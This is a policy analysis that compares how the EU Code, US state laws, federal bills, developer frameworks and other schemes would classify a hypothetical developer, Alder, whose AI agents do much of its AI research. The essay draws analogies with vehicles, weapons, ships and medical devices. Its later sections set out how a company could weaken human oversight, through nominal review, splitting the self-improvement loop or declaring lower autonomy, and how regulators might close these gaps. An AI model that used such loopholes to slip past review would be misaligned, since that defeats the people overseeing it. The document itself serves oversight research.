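Different rules would lead to different conclusions about a company's research even if the figures were exact and public. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder, has AI lead 30 per cent of its research tasks while people set the research agenda. Engineers review most changes to its next model, but 8 per cent go in without human review. AI alone has made Alder's progress 1.8 times as fast as before. Alder uses its newest model only inside the company.

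The verdicts also depend on facts that have little to do with automation. Alder does its research in California and Paris, sells older models in Europe, New York and Illinois, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It trained the new model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the past three years it earned $3 billion, half of it last year, and spent $6 billion on AI. Its tests suggest the model could not yet replace its research staff.

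### The verdicts

Alder would be large enough to be covered by the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Like the state laws, the bill would make large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. It would also require a yearly outside audit and set federal minimum requirements for frameworks, which must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The bill would cover companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so it could reach a research company with few sales, which California's law might exempt.

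Each developer's framework binds only the company that wrote it, so the table shows how Alder would classify itself if it had adopted that framework.

| Rule | Verdict on Alder | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably covered, with no fixed limit on automation | Recital 97 of the AI Act, then Alder's own risk tiers |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Covered, but no research threshold to cross | Duty to publish and follow a framework |
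| Anthropic's policy | Below the threshold, unless Alder expects its pace to double | "Observe or expect" twice the baseline rate |
| OpenAI's framework | Probably High, not Critical | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Probably at the acceleration level, not the automation level | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No duty | Applies only if a developer agrees to pre-deployment tests |
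| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Must join federal tests, but a high research score has no consequence | Duty starts with the first steps towards a training run |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework and yearly audit, but no research threshold | Computing power, revenue and AI spending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably illegal | Capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research |
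| Human Control Over AI Act | Undecidable | No public text |
| 2024 Beijing statement | Over the red line | "Without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Zheng and colleagues' permission grades | A4 | People do not approve or watch each step |

Alder's managers could go to prison for this research programme under the Sanders–Casar ban, while another bill would not require Alder to disclose it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would also impose a pause, during which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations, or deploy an unreleased one. Alder's model is 20 times over that limit, so the pause would stop Alder's work even if people did all the research.

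OpenAI's High level is a fairly safe guess, because Alder's researchers must have sped up by more than the company's overall progress did.

The last two rows depend on the unreviewed 8 per cent of changes. A manager at Alder might claim to have approved those changes in advance by approving the arrangement, but that is hard to reconcile with the word "explicit" in the Beijing statement. Under Zheng and colleagues' scale, agents at A3 may act without approval if someone can reverse the step or limit the damage. Alder can delete a line of code, but once that code has affected a trained model, the company may have to retrain the model to remove the effect.

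### Changing one fact at a time

Handing the research agenda to agents is arguably the largest transfer of control a laboratory can make, but it would change little under the binding rules. If Alder's agents began to set the agenda, the permission grade would rise from A4 to A5, because people would write only the policy within which the agents decide. Google's automation level might also rise, if "any team" means a single team and Alder had one that did nothing but choose research directions. No verdict would change under the state laws or the federal bills with a public text. The Code would require Alder to reconsider the risk of losing control, but what happened next would depend on tiers that Alder itself wrote.

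If people kept control of the agenda but reduced their review of each change to a click, the unreviewed share would stay at 8 per cent on paper, and Alder could report that figure under the monitoring bill. Alder could go from complying with the state law to breaching it, but only if it had promised in its framework that engineers would examine each change. If it had promised "human approval", it would still comply. The same would probably be true under the FRONTIER Act, unless the federal minimum requirements defined review.

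If progress rises from 1.8 to 2.1 times the old pace and nothing else changes, Alder crosses Anthropic's threshold, provided the trend also seems likely to bring further acceleration. Alder remains far from OpenAI's Critical level, whose speed criterion requires a fivefold acceleration. Its classification under Google's definition stays the same. A regulator might not be able to detect the change, since both figures fall within METR's margin of error for Anthropic.

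The size of the training run affects more verdicts than any of these changes does. If Alder had the same research figures but trained its model with 9 × 10^24 operations, it would fall outside the state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act. The EU would also not presume systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate the model. The Sanders–Casar clause on research would still apply. Most binding or proposed rules classify Alder by size, and only a few by the share of its research that AI does.

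### Cars, weapons, ships and devices beside AI research

The rules for other machines differ from those for AI research mainly in who classifies and on what evidence.

| Case | What it assesses | Who classifies | When | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | How a feature and a person divide the driving | The maker, or a public authority in Britain | Before road use | Design documents, increasingly with a safety case | Permits, crash reports, legal responsibility |
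| Weapons | Whether a weapon selects and engages targets | Pentagon officials | Before development and before fielding | Plans, then realistic tests | Approval or refusal |
| Ships | Each function at each stage of a voyage | The owner describes safe conditions | Before and during operation | The stated operating conditions | A responsible master who can intervene |
| Medical devices | Each change to approved software | The FDA, then the maker under an approved plan | Before sale and at each update | Tests named in the plan | Release or a new submission |
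| EU rules for AI models | Training compute, then risk | The provider, though the Commission can overrule it | From training onwards, with internal use in dispute | Compute, tests and reports | Safeguards and fines |
| Developers' frameworks | A model's ability or the pace of progress | The developer | On the developer's schedule | Tests and internal data | Safeguards the developer chose |
| State laws | The developer's size and its framework | The developer | Yearly, with quarterly summaries in California | The developer's assessments, plus audits in Illinois | Penalties for breaking the framework |
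| Monitoring bill | AI's part in research, and a model's ability to do it | The developer and federal testers | Before deployment | Company figures and tests | Disclosure |
| Sanders–Casar ban | A model's capacity | Ultimately a court | From possession onwards | Unsettled | Prison or dissolution |
| AISI's definition | Whether research needs human intervention | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | None yet |

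Regulators of cars, weapons, ships and devices assess a fixed object, such as a lane-keeping feature, a missile or a planned software update. They can collect evidence before anyone uses the object, which is why British ministers, Pentagon officials and the FDA can decide in advance. A research programme changes every week, and its owner holds nearly all the evidence. Training compute is the main exception, which helps explain why so many laws rely on it.

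One of the vaguest tests in the table carries the harshest consequence. The ban's sponsors have a more workable procedure in mind for after the pause. Roll Call reports that companies would submit plans to a new department before developing a model and get its final approval before public deployment. This resembles the Pentagon's two reviews, except that the Pentagon's second review comes before anyone fields the weapon. Alder never releases its model, so under the sponsors' procedure it might face only the first check.

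### How far the analogy with driving goes

The driving studies apply to AI research in that an engineer approving an agent's 300th change of the day may have stopped paying attention, like a driver whose car has stayed in its lane for a month.

SAE could list everything that counts as the dynamic driving task, and the list will be the same next year. But Alder's 30 per cent is an average over work as different as fixing a bug and choosing what to study, and new kinds of work appear as methods change. The programme might deserve a Level 4 for running experiments and a Level 1 for choosing them. A single grade would hide that difference, much as a single degree of autonomy hid the differences within a ship before the IMO turned to individual functions.

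A Level 3 car alerts the driver when they need to take over, but a flawed experiment may produce no alert at all. However, a laboratory can stop much more easily than a car in traffic. Alder could halt a training run for a week without endangering anyone, but that would not remove a flaw the previous model already contains.

That flaw could then affect the research that produces the next model. If Alder makes 1,000 changes to each new model, 80 go in without review. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious fault that a reviewer would have caught. The chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55 per cent. Over three generations it is about 91 per cent. The real risk could be higher if a faulty model were also worse at noticing faults, or lower if later tests caught them.

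A waiting period would give people a fixed time to look for such faults. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic itself waits 14 days. A longer wait helps only if someone examines the model during it, and Amodei's outline also includes placing outside evaluators within the companies and assessing risks before internal use.

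Despite all these differences, defenders of levels can fairly argue that a level only has to settle who is responsible and doesn't have to describe the work. SAE's levels do this for cars without measuring how well the cars drive.

An article in the National Law Review proposes a rule of this kind, modelled on financial regulation. Brokers must name the people who supervise their trading algorithms and can't escape liability by blaming the software. An AI developer would likewise have to name a senior person who answers for a highly autonomous system, understands it well enough to know when to step in, and has the authority to pause it. A model could not modify itself or build its successor without documented human approval. Supervision would become stricter as the system became more autonomous, so nobody would have to decide whether 30 per cent counts as high. Zheng and colleagues also connect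 their grades to accountability, and hold that no agent should have more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to answer for.

This reply works well for duties to supervise, and Germany's technical supervisors and the IMO's ship masters show that it can cover machines with nobody at the controls. It works less well for harm that appears late. A trading loss usually shows up within days, and the algorithm can be identified from the records. A fault in Alder's model might surface two generations later, after the named supervisor has left. No company could pay for a true catastrophe, either. And even with a responsible person named, someone still has to measure AI research for a government to know when it has become fast enough to need slowing down.

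### Complying on paper

A company can satisfy a rule about human involvement by making that involvement nominal. An engineer who approves 300 changes in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds for each. Regulation 157 comes closest to addressing this problem in law, because it requires the car to check that the driver is available. A law on AI research could similarly require companies to test reviewers, for instance by inserting known faults into the changes they review and recording how many they catch. EU legislators could also extend the AI Act's oversight duty for high-risk systems to research agents.

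A subtler way for Alder to avoid a definition would be to split the loop. One model could improve a second and the second improve the first, so that neither improves "itself". Alder could also run its agents in one subsidiary and train its models in another. California's law already counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for revenue and AI spending. The bill would also count the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a developer couldn't stay under the limit by training in stages.

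Rules on affiliates don't reach two unrelated companies. If Alder bought its training methods from an independent firm whose agents ran on Alder's model, each company would perform only half the loop. American banking law addresses a similar problem by making it a crime to split up a large cash deposit to avoid the report that banks must file on sums above $10,000, even though each small deposit would otherwise be legal. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban also propose penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" it, according to their release on Orlando Advocate. Prosecutors would often struggle to prove intent, since companies also buy research services for ordinary reasons. A duty to report which outside models and agents contributed to a new model would be easier to enforce.

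Many small models could also replace one large one that would have crossed a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act would make this easier over time, because officials could raise its threshold but not lower it, even as training became more efficient. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Secretary of Energy write a different definition if Congress approved it, according to CongressDocket.

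The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to declare a lower level of autonomy. Alder could describe its agents as coding assistants, much as Uber, in California, likened its test cars to Teslas. Uber's argument failed because the definition was based on what the technology can do, but such a definition doesn't help much if the company does all the testing. It is better to have somebody else make the decision before the system is used, as Britain does when it authorises self-driving cars.

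The FRONTIER Act has a version of this for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether such a company's framework is adequate and whether the company manages its risks properly. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives the assessor a strong reason to question a classification that favours the developer. Alder is too small for this review and would get only the yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, which it could pass even if it graded its agents too low.
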